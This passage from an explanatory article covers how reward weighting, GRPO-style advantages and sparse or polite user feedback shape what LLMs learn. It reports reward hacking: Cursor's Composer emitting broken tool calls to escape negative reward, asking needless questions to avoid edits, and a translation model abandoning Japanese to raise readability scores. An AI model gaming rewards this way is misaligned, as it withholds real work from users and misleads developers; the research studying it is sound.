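Coverage can make a signal's effective weight differ from its assigned weight, as when the travel assistant's many thank-yous outweigh a rare report of an invalid booking. In today's common training methods, a signal's influence also depends on how much it varies from one answer to the next.

### How often a signal arrives

Suppose the assistant's developers give a ticket check a weight of 5 but can afford to run it on only 5% of bookings. They give customers' thanks a weight of 1 and have a usable reaction to 90% of bookings. If a missing signal counts as zero, the most that each signal can add to the average reward is

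$$5\times 0.05=0.25 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1\times 0.90=0.90$$

The thanks can have 3.6 times the influence of the check, although their weight is one-fifth as large. To make their influence equal, the developers would have to raise the check's weight to 18 or run it on 18% of bookings.

They could instead average the check's results over only the bookings they checked. The check would then keep its full weight of 5, but each mistake by a checker would count twenty times as much as before. Adding signals can also weaken an old one. OpenAI concluded that the signals it added in its April 2025 update of ChatGPT had together weakened the influence of its primary signal.

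### Comparing answers to the same prompt

Many systems learn from the differences between scores, so a signal can arrive every time and still have no effect. In GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, the model writes several answers to one prompt, and a program or reward model scores each of them. The advantage of answer $j$ is

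$$A_j=\frac{r_j-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

where $r_j$ is its score, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the whole group. For the travel assistant's four draft replies, whose scores have a standard deviation of about 0.25, the division turns advantages of 0.3, 0.1, 0 and −0.4 into 1.18, 0.39, 0 and −1.57.

If all the scores are equal, the formula divides zero by zero, and standard software sets every advantage to zero. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward then has no effect on the update. If the developers use a KL penalty, only that penalty remains, and it just holds the model close to an earlier version. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a test on 190 mathematics problems that a small model had solved either every time or never in 512 attempts. The advantages vanished and the penalty dominated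 the updates.

A constraint that every sampled answer breaks therefore gives no push toward compliance, however large its weight. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) defines a measure of how often a reward can teach anything, which is the share of prompts whose answers differ in reward. If each answer independently meets a pass-or-fail constraint with probability $p$, a group of $G$ answers contains both passes and failures with probability

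$$1-p^G-(1-p)^G$$

When 2% of answers pass, only 8% of groups of four contain both a passing and a failing answer. Using groups of sixteen raises this to 28% but requires generating four times as much text per group.

The formula gives the same result when 98% of answers pass. If 97% of a travel assistant's draft bookings are valid, about 11% of groups of four would contain both valid and invalid drafts, and probably fewer, because mistakes cluster on difficult bookings. In the other groups, predicted thanks alone would determine which draft to reinforce. A constraint that the system usually meets can therefore have no effect on most updates, even when a program checks every draft.

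*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 across training checkpoints between a model's relative performance and the share of problems on which all its answers were wrong. Weaker models fail more problems anyway, so the correlation doesn't show how much of the difference in performance came from the lack of a training signal on those problems.

### When software adds the rewards first

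With several rewards, the simplest procedure is to add them and compute one advantage from the total. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, worked out how closely that advantage follows each reward. For large groups and rewards that are uncorrelated with one another, the correlation between reward $i$ and the advantage is

$$\frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2+\dots+\sigma_K^2}}$$

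where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of reward $i$ among the answers and $K$ is the number of rewards. Two equally weighted rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5 have correlations of 0.20 and 0.98 with the advantage, so the second almost entirely determines what the system learns.

The formula multiplies each signal's standard deviation by its assigned weight. Suppose the ticket check has a weight of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, while predicted thanks have a weight of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The products are 0.5 and 1, and the correlations are 0.45 and 0.89. The developers gave the check five times the weight of predicted thanks, but it has half the influence, even with both signals present for every draft.

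Ichihara and colleagues trained small language models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, using the sum of a reward for accuracy and a reward for readability. The readability scores varied more. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters raised its readability score from 0.67 to 0.90, while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. It did this by avoiding difficult Japanese words, and eventually it stopped writing in Japanese. An AI judge not used in training preferred its translations to the original model's in only 36% of comparisons. When the researchers standardised each reward before adding them, the judge preferred the trained model's translations in 69% of comparisons.

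A Japanese model called Sarashina also lost accuracy under the summed reward, but the judge still preferred its translations to the original model's 66% of the time, apparently because the gain in readability outweighed the loss of accuracy. The standardised version did better, at 77%.

An accurate signal can still have little influence. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training is slow whenever a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the answers a policy is likely to write, even if it ranks every pair correctly. The minimum time needed for a given improvement grows with the inverse cube root of the variance in scores, so a variance a thousand times smaller makes that minimum ten times longer. A less accurate reward model can train a policy faster if it separates the answers more widely. The paper also shows that the same reward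 model can separate one policy's answers well and another's hardly at all. A signal's effective weight can therefore change from one revision to the next even though nobody has changed the signal or its assigned weight.

### Scoring each goal separately

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the chip company NVIDIA, describes another fault in adding rewards before standardising them, as GRPO does. Suppose a model writes two answers and there are two pass-or-fail goals. If one answer meets neither goal, GRPO gives the other an advantage of 0.71 whether it meets one goal or both. GDPO standardises each reward within the group, adds the results, and then rescales across the whole batch of prompts. Before rescaling, the better answer has an advantage of 0.71 if it meets one goal and 1.41 if it meets both.

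GDPO preserves more information about the answers than GRPO but doesn't make the assigned weights reliable. Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek reasoning models on mathematics problems with rewards for a correct answer and for staying within 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). With the smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter model, the length reward reached its maximum within about the first 100 of 500 training steps, while correctness fell. Correctness later recovered, more fully with GDPO than with GRPO.

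When the researchers cut the weight on length for the 7-billion-parameter model from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5, the share of overlong answers on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a cut to 0.25 clearly relaxed the limit. Their explanation is that the model tends to maximise an easier reward whatever its weight, unless the difference in weights is large enough to offset the difference in difficulty.

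*Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar problem in models that write formal descriptions of business processes. For one model, equal weights beat all three unequal sets on every quality measured, including those the unequal weights were meant to favour. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model responded better to the weights, but not always in the intended direction.

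Liu and colleagues had more success when they changed the reward so that it rewarded brevity only if the answer was also correct. GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. With this reward, smaller changes in the length weight had the expected effect.

GDPO's results have not held up in every study. *DVAO* (Jiang, Song and colleagues, 2026) used it to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model for accuracy and brevity. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell from 33.3% to 14.7%, while almost every answer met the length limit, which was the easier goal. Separate standardisation without GDPO's final rescaling reached 45.4%, so the drop seems to have come from the rescaling or from how the team implemented it.

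### When the secondary goal overrides the primary one

Standardising the rewards separately still leaves a sum, and a large secondary term can reverse its sign. Yuan, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, call this advantage priority inversion. Suppose correctness is the primary goal and brevity an auxiliary goal with a weight of 0.5. A short answer has a primary advantage of −0.5 and an auxiliary advantage of 1.2. Its total is

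$$-0.5+0.5\times1.2=+0.1$$

Training therefore makes the answer more likely, although it did worse than the others on the goal that matters more.

Inversion happens whenever the two advantages have opposite signs and the weighted auxiliary one is larger in magnitude. A weight below 0.42 would prevent it for this answer, but an answer with the same auxiliary advantage and a primary advantage of −0.1 would need a weight below 0.083. The closer the primary advantage is to zero, the smaller the weight must be. Lowering the weight therefore makes inversions rarer but doesn't rule them out, and it also weakens the auxiliary signal where the two goals agree.

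The correction that Yuan and colleagues propose, called PAPO, treats agreement and conflict differently. When the primary and auxiliary advantages have the same sign, it adds them as usual. When they conflict, it uses

$$A_{\text{agg}}=A_{\text{pri}}\left[1-\tanh\!\left(\frac{\alpha|A_{\text{aux}}|}{|A_{\text{pri}}|+\epsilon}\right)\right]$$

where $\alpha$ is the auxiliary weight and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The function $\tanh$ rises from 0 toward 1 as its input grows but never reaches 1. The bracket therefore stays positive, and the auxiliary signal can shrink the primary advantage but cannot reverse it. The short answer gets −0.5 × (1 − tanh 1.2), or about −0.083, in place of +0.1.

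The software then subtracts the group's mean from each result and divides by the group's spread. Yuan and colleagues prove that an answer with a positive primary advantage still ranks above every answer with a negative one. This is because PAPO has kept the signs, and the rescaling applies the same increasing function to every answer, so it cannot change their order.

But it can change their signs. Suppose a model writes four answers to a problem. One is correct but too long, two are wrong and short, and one is wrong and too long. The table uses $\alpha=1$, as in the main experiments.

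| Answer | Correctness advantage | Brevity advantage | Final advantage, signals added | Final advantage, PAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 1.73 | −1 | 0.80 | 1.19 |
| Wrong, short (each of two) | −0.58 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Wrong, long | −0.58 | −1 | −1.72 | −1.58 |

PAPO first gives the short wrong answers values of about −0.04. Subtracting the group's mean of −0.20 makes these values positive, so training still reinforces the answers, though less than half as strongly as before. Yuan and colleagues do not count this as an inversion, because it comes from a shift in the point of comparison. But in this group the brevity signal caused that shift by adding to the penalty on the long wrong answer. With correctness alone, all three wrong answers would have had a negative advantage.

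PAPO's experimental gains are nevertheless large. Yuan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer mathematics problems correctly within 8,000 tokens. The original model averaged 53.4% accuracy on six benchmarks. GRPO with added rewards reduced this to 51.0%, while PAPO raised it to 59.9%. PAPO also kept more answers within the limit, 87.6% against 81.2%.

They repeated the comparison using PPO, an older method that uses a second network to help assign an advantage to each token. Average accuracy was 43.6% with the rewards added together and 56.6% with PAPO, although part of that gain came from giving each reward its own predictor. On AIME 2024, PPO with the rewards added together showed the pattern of proxy drift within a single training run, as accuracy fell from 56.7% to 23.3% while the share of answers within the limit rose from 33.3% to 43.3%.

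Those figures come from one answer per problem, and an AIME year has only 30 problems. When the researchers sampled several answers to each, PPO's fall on AIME 2024 was smaller, from 50.7% to 41.3%. PAPO still had higher average accuracy than GRPO, 60.0% to 52.5%, but now kept fewer answers within the limit, 89.9% to 96.9%. Some of PAPO's accuracy came from allowing longer answers, as expected of a method that puts correctness first.

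PAPO also helped on other tasks. In a test of when to use tools, it reached 89.9% accuracy, compared with 87.7% for GRPO, with the same average number of tool calls. With safety as the primary goal and helpfulness as the auxiliary one, PAPO made models that read images and text safer and kept them helpful. This setup is closer to a product with a safety constraint, but the researchers had a score for safety throughout.

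### A goal that is almost met

An easy goal can keep influencing updates after the system has little left to learn about it. Suppose 95% of answers have the right format. If one answer in a group of four has a formatting error, standardising each signal separately gives that answer an advantage of −1.73 on format and the other three 0.58 each. These advantages would be the same if formatting errors were common in other groups.

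With graded scores, standardisation can also magnify noise. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which four answers score almost equally on an easy goal, with chance differences of at most 0.05 from their average. Standardisation turns that 0.05 into 1.41. One answer makes a real improvement on the harder goal, so its standardised score there is 1.73, while the others get −0.58. If that answer happens to have the lowest score on the easy goal, its total is 1.73 − 1.41 = 0.32. The answer with the luckiest score on the easy goal gets 1.41 − 0.58 = 0.84 and ranks above it.

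Jiang and colleagues give more weight to rewards with a larger standard deviation, whereas Ichihara and colleagues tried to remove the standard deviation's influence. Which approach is better depends on why a reward varies little. If the only reason is the units it was scored in, equalising the rewards' influence is right. If all the answers are already good, reducing the reward's weight is reasonable, but if they are all bad, doing so hides the failure. A pass-or-fail reward has a standard deviation of 0.14 whether 2% or 98% of answers pass. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean, as He and colleagues do, gives 7 in the first case and 0.14 in the second.

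Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, measure directly how nearly the system has met each goal. Their method, SA-MRPO, builds on GDPO. It computes each reward's saturation from its average $\bar r$ over the current batch and multiplies the assigned weight by a power of what remains:

$$s=\frac{\bar r-r_{\min}}{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}, \qquad \tilde w=w(1-s)^\gamma$$

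Here $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest possible rewards, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly saturation lowers a reward's weight. At $\gamma=0$ the method reduces to GDPO. Suppose the format reward averages 0.95 and the correctness reward averages 0.40, both with an assigned weight of 1. At $\gamma=1$ their new weights are 0.05 and 0.60, so correctness counts twelve times as much as format.

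This can reverse an answer's advantage. Let $b_1$ and $b_2$ be the unmet fractions $1-s$ for the easy and the hard goal. If an answer has a positive advantage $A_1$ on the easy goal and a negative one $A_2$ on the hard goal, and the sum under the original weights is positive, its sign changes at

$$\gamma^*=\frac{\ln\!\big(w_1A_1/(w_2|A_2|)\big)}{\ln(b_2/b_1)}$$

Training reinforces a well-formatted but wrong answer with advantages of 1.5 and −0.5 when $\gamma$ is below a threshold of ln 3 / ln 12, or about 0.44, and discourages it when $\gamma$ is above that threshold. Wang and colleagues note that this result for a single answer does not imply that the whole update reverses.

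On mathematics problems, their method beat GDPO on accuracy in 12 of 15 comparisons across three training set-ups and five benchmarks. The largest gain was from 11.5% to 16.5% on AIME 2024. It also produced more overlong answers in 10 of the 15, though never more than 1.7%. Each set-up had only one training run, so some of the smaller differences may be chance.

A further experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to give shorter answers, with two or three runs per method. SA-MRPO averaged 49.9% accuracy on four benchmarks, against 42.6% for GDPO and 47.4% for the method of He and colleagues. The original model had scored 47.8% with answers more than twice as long as SA-MRPO's. Most of the methods therefore lost accuracy when they shortened answers, but SA-MRPO largely avoided this. On three of four programming benchmarks, SA-MRPO also passed more tests than GDPO.

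It takes an experiment to find out which goal saturates first. In a tool-calling experiment by He and colleagues, correctness levelled off after about 25 to 30 steps, before the format reward had made most of its gains. A goal that sounds easy, or that a program can check quickly, may still be slow for a particular model to learn.

Saturation also depends on an accurate reward. Wang and colleagues tested this by setting the length reward to zero for a fixed share of answers, whatever their real length. With 30% of rewards corrupted, the average length reward could not exceed 0.7, so the goal always appeared at least 30% unmet and kept weight that it should have lost. SA-MRPO lost 2.1 or 2.7 percentage points of accuracy, depending on $\gamma$, compared with 5.9 for GDPO and 10.2 for the method of Jiang and colleagues. Training without corruption had raised accuracy by only 9.9 to 11.7 points.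 With 10% corrupted, no method lost more than 0.4 points. Again there was one run per condition, and the experiment corrupted only the easy length reward. Errors in the correctness reward would be more worrying for a product.

Reducing the weight of nearly met goals also causes a problem for constraints that a system must keep meeting. Suppose a program checks every ticket the travel assistant books. At launch, the assistant receives thanks for 60% of bookings and produces valid tickets for 97%. With assigned weights of 1 and 5 and $\gamma=1$, thanks have a weight of 0.40 and validity only 0.15. Once thanks have risen to 75% and validity has fallen to 92%, the weights are 0.25 and 0.40. The method increases the weight on validity only after the assistant has begun to produce invalid tickets more often. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that reweighting does not require the system to preserve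 goals it has already met.

### When every answer fails the hard goal

Neither PAPO nor SA-MRPO can supply a correctness signal when every answer in a group is wrong, because each answer then has a correctness advantage of zero. SA-MRPO may give correctness a large weight, but it multiplies that weight by zero. PAPO's guarantee excludes answers with a primary advantage of zero, and for those answers its formula passes the whole weighted auxiliary advantage into the update. Unless the software discards the group, training will favour the shortest wrong answer.

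Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LightningRL*, encountered this problem when they rewarded both accuracy and speed in training models that write many tokens at once. When no answer in a group was correct, the speed reward dominated the total, and they report that reward hacking often followed. They then kept a prompt only if at least one answer was correct and the answers differed enough in speed. They also added a training term that makes correct answers more likely; without it, accuracy drifted downward on a set of school mathematics problems. The filter prevents the harmful update but also discards the prompts on which the model most needs help.

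Liu and colleagues' conditional reward has the same benefit and drawback. It rewards brevity only in correct answers, so a group of wrong answers produces no update. Yuan and colleagues criticise such rules for discarding useful distinctions among failed answers, but here those distinctions cause the harm.

Another approach is to train a specialist model for each goal and have a student model learn from them. Jang and Campos (2026), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, rank the goals, find the highest-ranked one on which a student's answer falls short, and use that goal's specialist to correct it. They remove any part of the correction that opposes a higher-ranked specialist. On three mathematics benchmarks, this preserved the top-priority abilities better than the existing methods they tested. Because a specialist's correction does not depend on comparing answers within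 a group, it may work even when every answer in the group fails. But training the specialist requires a good enough signal in the first place.

### Features that are easier to learn

Signals also compete inside a single network as it learns to predict one label. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes a small network that sorts points into two classes. After a slight shift in the points, horizontal position alone separates the classes, and the network learns to ignore vertical position. Once the network can classify an example correctly from one feature, that example has little further effect on training, so it does little to make the network learn the other feature.

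Reward models can have the same problem because they train on a similar loss. When a model gives two replies equal scores, training pushes the scores apart with a strength of 0.5. If the model already scores the preferred reply 4 points higher because it sounds more cheerful, the strength is only 0.018, so the model learns almost nothing from the pair about which reply described the ticket correctly.

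*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the right label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). In artificial data where one feature was more predictive and another more available, linear models showed relatively little bias, but networks with even one hidden layer relied too much on the more available feature.

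Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) found in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* that networks move from simple shortcuts to more complex features as data increase, but only when the better predictions justify the added complexity. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a network learns a shortcut more easily when it correlates more strongly with the true label. A proxy that usually agrees with the true goal is therefore especially easy to learn in its place. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) proposes using a small model to find examples that it learns slowly, then repeating them in the training data so that the main model learns easy and difficult features at more even speeds.

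These studies make it plausible that a reward model trained on customers' reactions would learn tone before accuracy. They mostly used classification tasks or ordinary language-model training, so they do not show how often this happens with feedback from a product's users.

### What "salience" can mean here

An easy signal can become more salient to the system in the sense that it gains more influence on updates. Researchers can test for this by computing how closely the advantages follow each reward, counting the answers whose advantage changes sign when a reward is removed, or changing a weight and retraining. The experiments by Ichihara, Liu, Yuan and Wang and their colleagues all support this claim.

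They provide much less support for the idea that the model notices or attends to the easy signal. An advantage is a number that training software calculates after the model has written its answers, and the model need not represent the reward at all. A zero advantage on ticket validity also doesn't mean that the model has no information about whether the ticket is valid. The shortcut studies come closer to showing this because they examine which features a network's predictions depend on, but a network may also represent features that its predictions don't use.

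A model may represent something other than what its training rewarded. The Redwood Research author's models admitted to having skipped work once they were asked, which suggests such a difference. To learn what a model represents, researchers would have to examine its internal activity or question it in ways that its training did not reward.

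## What a system learns when feedback is missing, late or uninformed

A company can weight only the feedback that reaches its training software. For the travel assistant, feedback can fail in three ways before any weighting begins. A customer may book a flight and never write back. Another may miss a connection in August and only then complain about a booking made in May, too late for anyone to tell which of the assistant's replies caused the problem. A third may immediately thank the assistant for a ticket in the wrong name, because the mistake is in the airline's records, where the customer cannot see it.

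Changing the weights on feedback scores does little to fix feedback that is missing, late or uninformed. A missing reaction has no score to multiply, and thanks from a customer who could not check the ticket look exactly like thanks from one who could. Developers must also choose how the software treats an attempt that gets no reaction, and a careless choice can teach the system something nobody intended.

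### When failed attempts drop out of the data

This happened twice to Composer, Cursor's coding agent. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues described both incidents and the training loop that produced them. Cursor collects billions of tokens from programmers' sessions with the current version of Composer, converts their reactions into rewards, and adjusts all the model's weights. The cycle takes about five hours.

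Composer often has to call tools, for example to read a file or run a terminal command. The training software originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer then began to emit broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded attempt could not earn a negative reward.

A little arithmetic shows how this can come about. Suppose a proper attempt earns $a$ if it succeeds and $-b$ if it fails, and succeeds with probability $p$. Its average reward is

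$$pa-(1-p)b$$

which is positive only if $p>b/(a+b)$. A discarded attempt contributes nothing to the update, which amounts to a reward of zero. If $a$ and $b$ are both 1, a proper attempt at a task with a 20% chance of success earns −0.6 on average, while a broken call earns 0. Training makes the proper attempt less likely. The probabilities of all the possible actions must still add up to one, so the broken call becomes more likely even though nothing ever rewarded it. Jackson and colleagues write that Composer "figured out" the trick, but the arithmetic works without any intention to cheat.

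A reward of zero for doing nothing is useful in Cursor Tab, which should not show a suggestion that the programmer would probably reject. But a programmer who asks an agent to fix a bug wants it to try. Cursor corrected the fault by counting broken tool calls as negative examples. If a broken call gets a reward of -1, the same as a failed attempt, then a proper attempt earns more on average whenever it has any chance of success.

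Training on live users makes it harder to separate bad attempts from hard tasks. In simulation, a developer can have a model try one task 16 or 128 times and compare the results. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplies part of Cursor's training infrastructure, points out that a real request produces only one attempt. Unless the software estimates the task's difficulty in some other way, a failure at a nearly impossible task trains the model against trying at all.

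In the second, subtler incident, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions where an edit would have been risky. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, so it was not penalised for code it did not write. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never made an unnecessary question worse than a risky edit. The rate of editing fell, and Jackson and colleagues write that it would have dropped steeply if they had not changed the reward function to stabilise it. The company's own monitoring revealed the problem, although Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating hard to hide.

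This looks like proxy drift. Over successive revisions, Composer did less of the work that programmers had asked for, because the way the software scored a missing edit kept its reward from falling.

Cursor also reports gains from the same kind of training. In a comparison on live users, Composer 1.5's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delays fell by 10.3%. None of these figures directly measures whether the code was correct. The first figure could also rise if the agent made only safe edits, since more of those would stay in the codebase. A developer would have to read it alongside the share of requests that ended with no edit.

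### Learning from complaints

Most users never give explicit feedback. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts the share willing to do so at 1–3% and notes that these users often hold extreme opinions. The conversations themselves contain more feedback, most of it negative. In a collection of 88,920 conversations with ChatGPT, an automated classifier found dissatisfaction in 12% and satisfaction in 5%. A person who is unhappy with an answer has more reason to write again than one who is satisfied.

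A developer who trains only on approval wastes much of the available feedback. Wang and colleagues propose a method that uses complaints. The current model rewrites a reply that a user disliked, using the complaint as guidance, and is then trained to prefer the new reply to the old one. The next round uses the same complaints, but the improved model writes fresh replies.

On WildBench, a benchmark of difficult requests from real users, two rounds of training with about 4,000 examples raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 48.7 to 51.1. Using all of the roughly 11,000 complaints brought it to 51.7. An earlier method, which used the replies that had satisfied users as its good examples, lowered the same model's score from 48.7 to 37.9. A 14-billion-parameter model started at 55.1, rose to 57.6 with the newer method and fell to 44.0 with the earlier one.

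These results show that developers can learn from users' complaints even when users never give praise. They are weaker evidence about drift, because the complaints concerned ChatGPT's replies and the researchers used them to train a different model. Nobody checked that each new reply was correct. The method assumes that a model usually does better once it has read the complaint, which is reasonable if the complaint identifies the fault, but people complain only about faults they notice.

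### When the verdict comes long after the mistake

Composer usually gets a reaction within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect the wait to grow as agents take on longer jobs and return to the programmer only every few hours. They also expect the feedback to become rarer but clearer, because the programmer will be judging finished work.

Clear feedback on a whole job does not show which of the agent's actions deserve credit or blame. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, told Sequoia Capital that the problem gets harder as the work gets longer, because the model receives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down only at the end.

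If one kind of mistake lowers a job's chance of success from 50% to 40%, a developer who compares 200 jobs with the mistake to 200 without it can expect a difference in success rates about twice its standard error, roughly the usual threshold for telling a real effect from random variation. If the mistake lowers the chance only to 49%, the same comparison takes about 20,000 jobs of each kind.

A single bad tool call in a long session is one such mistake. In its account of the later Composer 2.5, Cursor explains that the model gets an error message, continues with valid calls and ends up with almost the same reward. Cursor now inserts a hint at the faulty step, such as a reminder of which tools are available. The hint makes the wrong tool less probable and a valid one more probable, and Cursor trains the model toward those new probabilities at that step alone. This corrects the specific error,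 but it works only for mistakes that somebody can already recognise and locate.

Late feedback is also a problem when a company updates its model quickly. Jackson and colleagues explain that the calculation behind Cursor Tab's updates is valid only for actions that the current policy produced, and after an update the old data come from a different policy. Cursor therefore tries to release each version and collect its data quickly, which took 1.5 to 2 hours for Tab. It trains Composer almost entirely on data from the current version.

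If Cursor released a new Composer every five hours, a bug report that arrived after a week would be about a model 33 versions old. The company could still turn the report into a test, but the report would fit poorly into a training run that relies on fresh data. A fast training cycle therefore favours quick reactions over slow evidence, even before anyone decides how to weight them. Cassano expects Cursor to lengthen its cycle again as Composer's jobs get longer.

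### Judges that choose a model's lessons

These problems can accumulate over many revisions. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studied them in 127 simulated runs lasting from 14 days to a year. In each run, a small Qwen3 language model works through 30 tasks a day, and a simulated user reacts to every attempt. A judge decides which attempts were good enough to learn from. Overnight, the software trains a small set of added weights on the day's accepted attempts and on recent earlier ones. Regular exams on separate tasks measure the result.

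Most runs used the smaller model (0.6 billion parameters) on WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent must find and buy a product that fits a request. Scores range from 0 to 100. The first experiment compared five arrangements over 14 days, with four or five completed runs of each.

| Who accepts attempts as lessons | Average score on day 14 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's own check of the outcome | 63.2 | 0.2 |
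| A rule that reads the user's verdict without error | 41.6 | 23.1 |
| The model itself | 27.0 | 11.9 |
| The model itself, after hearing the user | 23.1 | 17.0 |
| Nobody (no training) | 14.2 | 2.2 |

These scores mostly reflect whether the agent finished a purchase. Before any training, it bought something in 19% of exam tasks and earned an average of 67 points per purchase, for an overall score of about 13. After two weeks of lessons chosen by the true outcome, it bought something in 99% of tasks and earned 63 points per purchase, for an overall score of about 62. It had learned to complete purchases but not to choose better products. In runs that "collapsed" to a score of 3 or below, the agent had nearly stopped buying.

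The models that judged their own work improved quickly, reaching an average of 55 on day 7, and then fell by about half in a week. Showing the model the user's reaction before it judged did not help. Kongsilp ran five models with this setup for a year. Their average peaked at 52 around day 6, was back at its starting level of 15 by day 14, and ended the year at 5, with three of the five at zero. A single run that learned from the true outcome reached 64 by day 14 and ended the year at 61. Redesigning the trainable weights to protect earlier learning did not stop the decline in a separate two-week test.

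Failed attempts that the models accepted as lessons made up 17–47% of the total, but Kongsilp found only a weak link between that share and the final score among the self-judging runs. Part of the decline may come from extra training that the runs judged by outcome did not have. In the self-judging runs, the agent got a second try after a rejected attempt, and the software trained it to prefer a successful retry to the original.

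### Polite thanks for a failed purchase

As an alternative to self-judging, Kongsilp built a feedback reader, a separate small model that does not change during a run. It receives the request, the type of action the user took next and the user's words, but not what the agent did. It scores the reaction as approval or disapproval, or gives no score if the reaction is unclear.

The first version learned from about 45,500 reactions, most of them with satisfaction labels from an existing dataset. With simulated users who responded plainly to the outcome, four of its five runs scored between 34 and 59 on day 14, after accepting at most seven lessons each. But when Kongsilp tried it on harder cases, it gave the top score to the reaction of a user who thanked the agent for trying and left to look elsewhere. For the second version, a much larger model labelled the training reactions and wrote examples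 of sarcasm, reluctant acceptance and polite unhappiness.

Kongsilp then tested the second version with users who behave more like people, sometimes complaining, sometimes moving on without comment and sometimes giving up politely. Two of the five runs reached 55 and 57 by day 14. The other three fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night and never recovered. That night, each of the three had learned from at least one and at most three failed attempts that the reader had scored as successes. In one such attempt, a user wanted men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60, and the agent bought nothing. The user wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me" and left. The reader gave the attempt 100 points, with 92% confidence.

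The users in these cases knew that the agent had failed but were too polite to say so directly, although a careful reader could have told from their words. A customer who cannot see the result, by contrast, does not have that information.

A few mistakes could do so much damage partly because a failed attempt could count more in training than a successful one. These runs had at most six lessons on the first night, and the software counted every step of an attempt separately. A successful purchase took three or four steps, while a failed attempt could run to the limit of 15 and so count as much as four successes. A model trained on such an attempt bought less often, which led to more failures that users could respond to politely. In the three collapsed runs, 96–100% of all lessons were failed attempts. When Kongsilp counted each attempt once and trained the model only after five new lessons,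 two of five runs still collapsed.

The third version first checks whether a reaction is a clear verdict on the result, and scores it only if it is. Sarcasm, silence, moving on and thanks for the effort do not count. On reactions recorded in the earlier runs, this version mistook 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints for success, compared with 15.8% for the second version. It also recognised fewer plain acceptances, 59% compared with 70%. Four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the 63 scored by runs judged by outcome. The fifth collapsed after learning from a single polite give-up on the first night.

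The third version reads reactions better partly because Kongsilp knew the test when writing its labelling guide. He wrote the guide after seeing the second version fail, and it includes an example almost identical to the case of the user who wanted loafers. Using a larger model to read reactions does not clearly solve the problem either. The 32-billion-parameter model that supplied the labels had written the politely unhappy and sarcastic reactions itself, yet it mistook half of them for approval.

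Across 97 of the 14-day WebShop runs, those that drew a larger share of their lessons from failed attempts tended to have lower final scores (rank correlation −0.81). Part of this correlation is circular, because a model that has collapsed has only failures left to learn from. Without the runs judged by outcome, the correlation is −0.61. The first night is a cleaner comparison because all the runs start from about the same level. Of the 20 runs with a feedback reader, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those had final scores of 3 or below. Of the other thirteen, only one finished below 28, and it had never accepted a lesson.

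Keeping most failed attempts out of the lessons did not stop scores from falling over a longer period. Kongsilp extended the runs with the third reader to 60 days. The four runs that had not collapsed scored 36–44 on day 30 and 9–22 on day 60, even though at most 10% of their lessons were failed attempts. These runs learned from about two attempts a day. The runs judged by outcome learned from 20 or 21 a day, and their scores stayed near 62.

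Kongsilp leaves the cause open and suggests limiting a run judged by outcome to two lessons a day to see whether it fades too. How often lessons repeat may matter. Each night's training uses the most recent 40 to 50 lessons, which take about two days to accumulate in a run judged by outcome but about three weeks in one with the third reader. The runs with the third reader therefore trained on the same few purchases night after night.

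### Customers who cannot see the result

Kongsilp had programmed the WebShop users to always react to the true outcome. The last experiment removed that advantage and used $\tau^2$-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which the agent changes bookings and orders in a database under written rules. Gemini 3 Flash played the customer, who could see the conversation but not the database. The agents practised on airline and retail tasks for 30 days, and their exams also included telecom tasks.

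In one conversation, a customer wanted the agent to cancel every flight they had booked. The agent failed, but the customer thanked it, and the third feedback reader scored the conversation 100 with 99% confidence. The reader had correctly recognised sincere thanks. Across all runs that learned from customers' reactions, 80% of the conversations used as lessons were failures. The larger model, with 1.7 billion parameters, completed about a fifth of such tasks at the start, so the reader selected successes about as well as a random draw would have.

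In Kongsilp's account, a reaction carries no information that the user did not have. Information theory has a general version of this. Let $Y$ be the true outcome, $S$ what the customer saw and $R$ the reaction. If the outcome can affect the reaction only through what the customer saw, then

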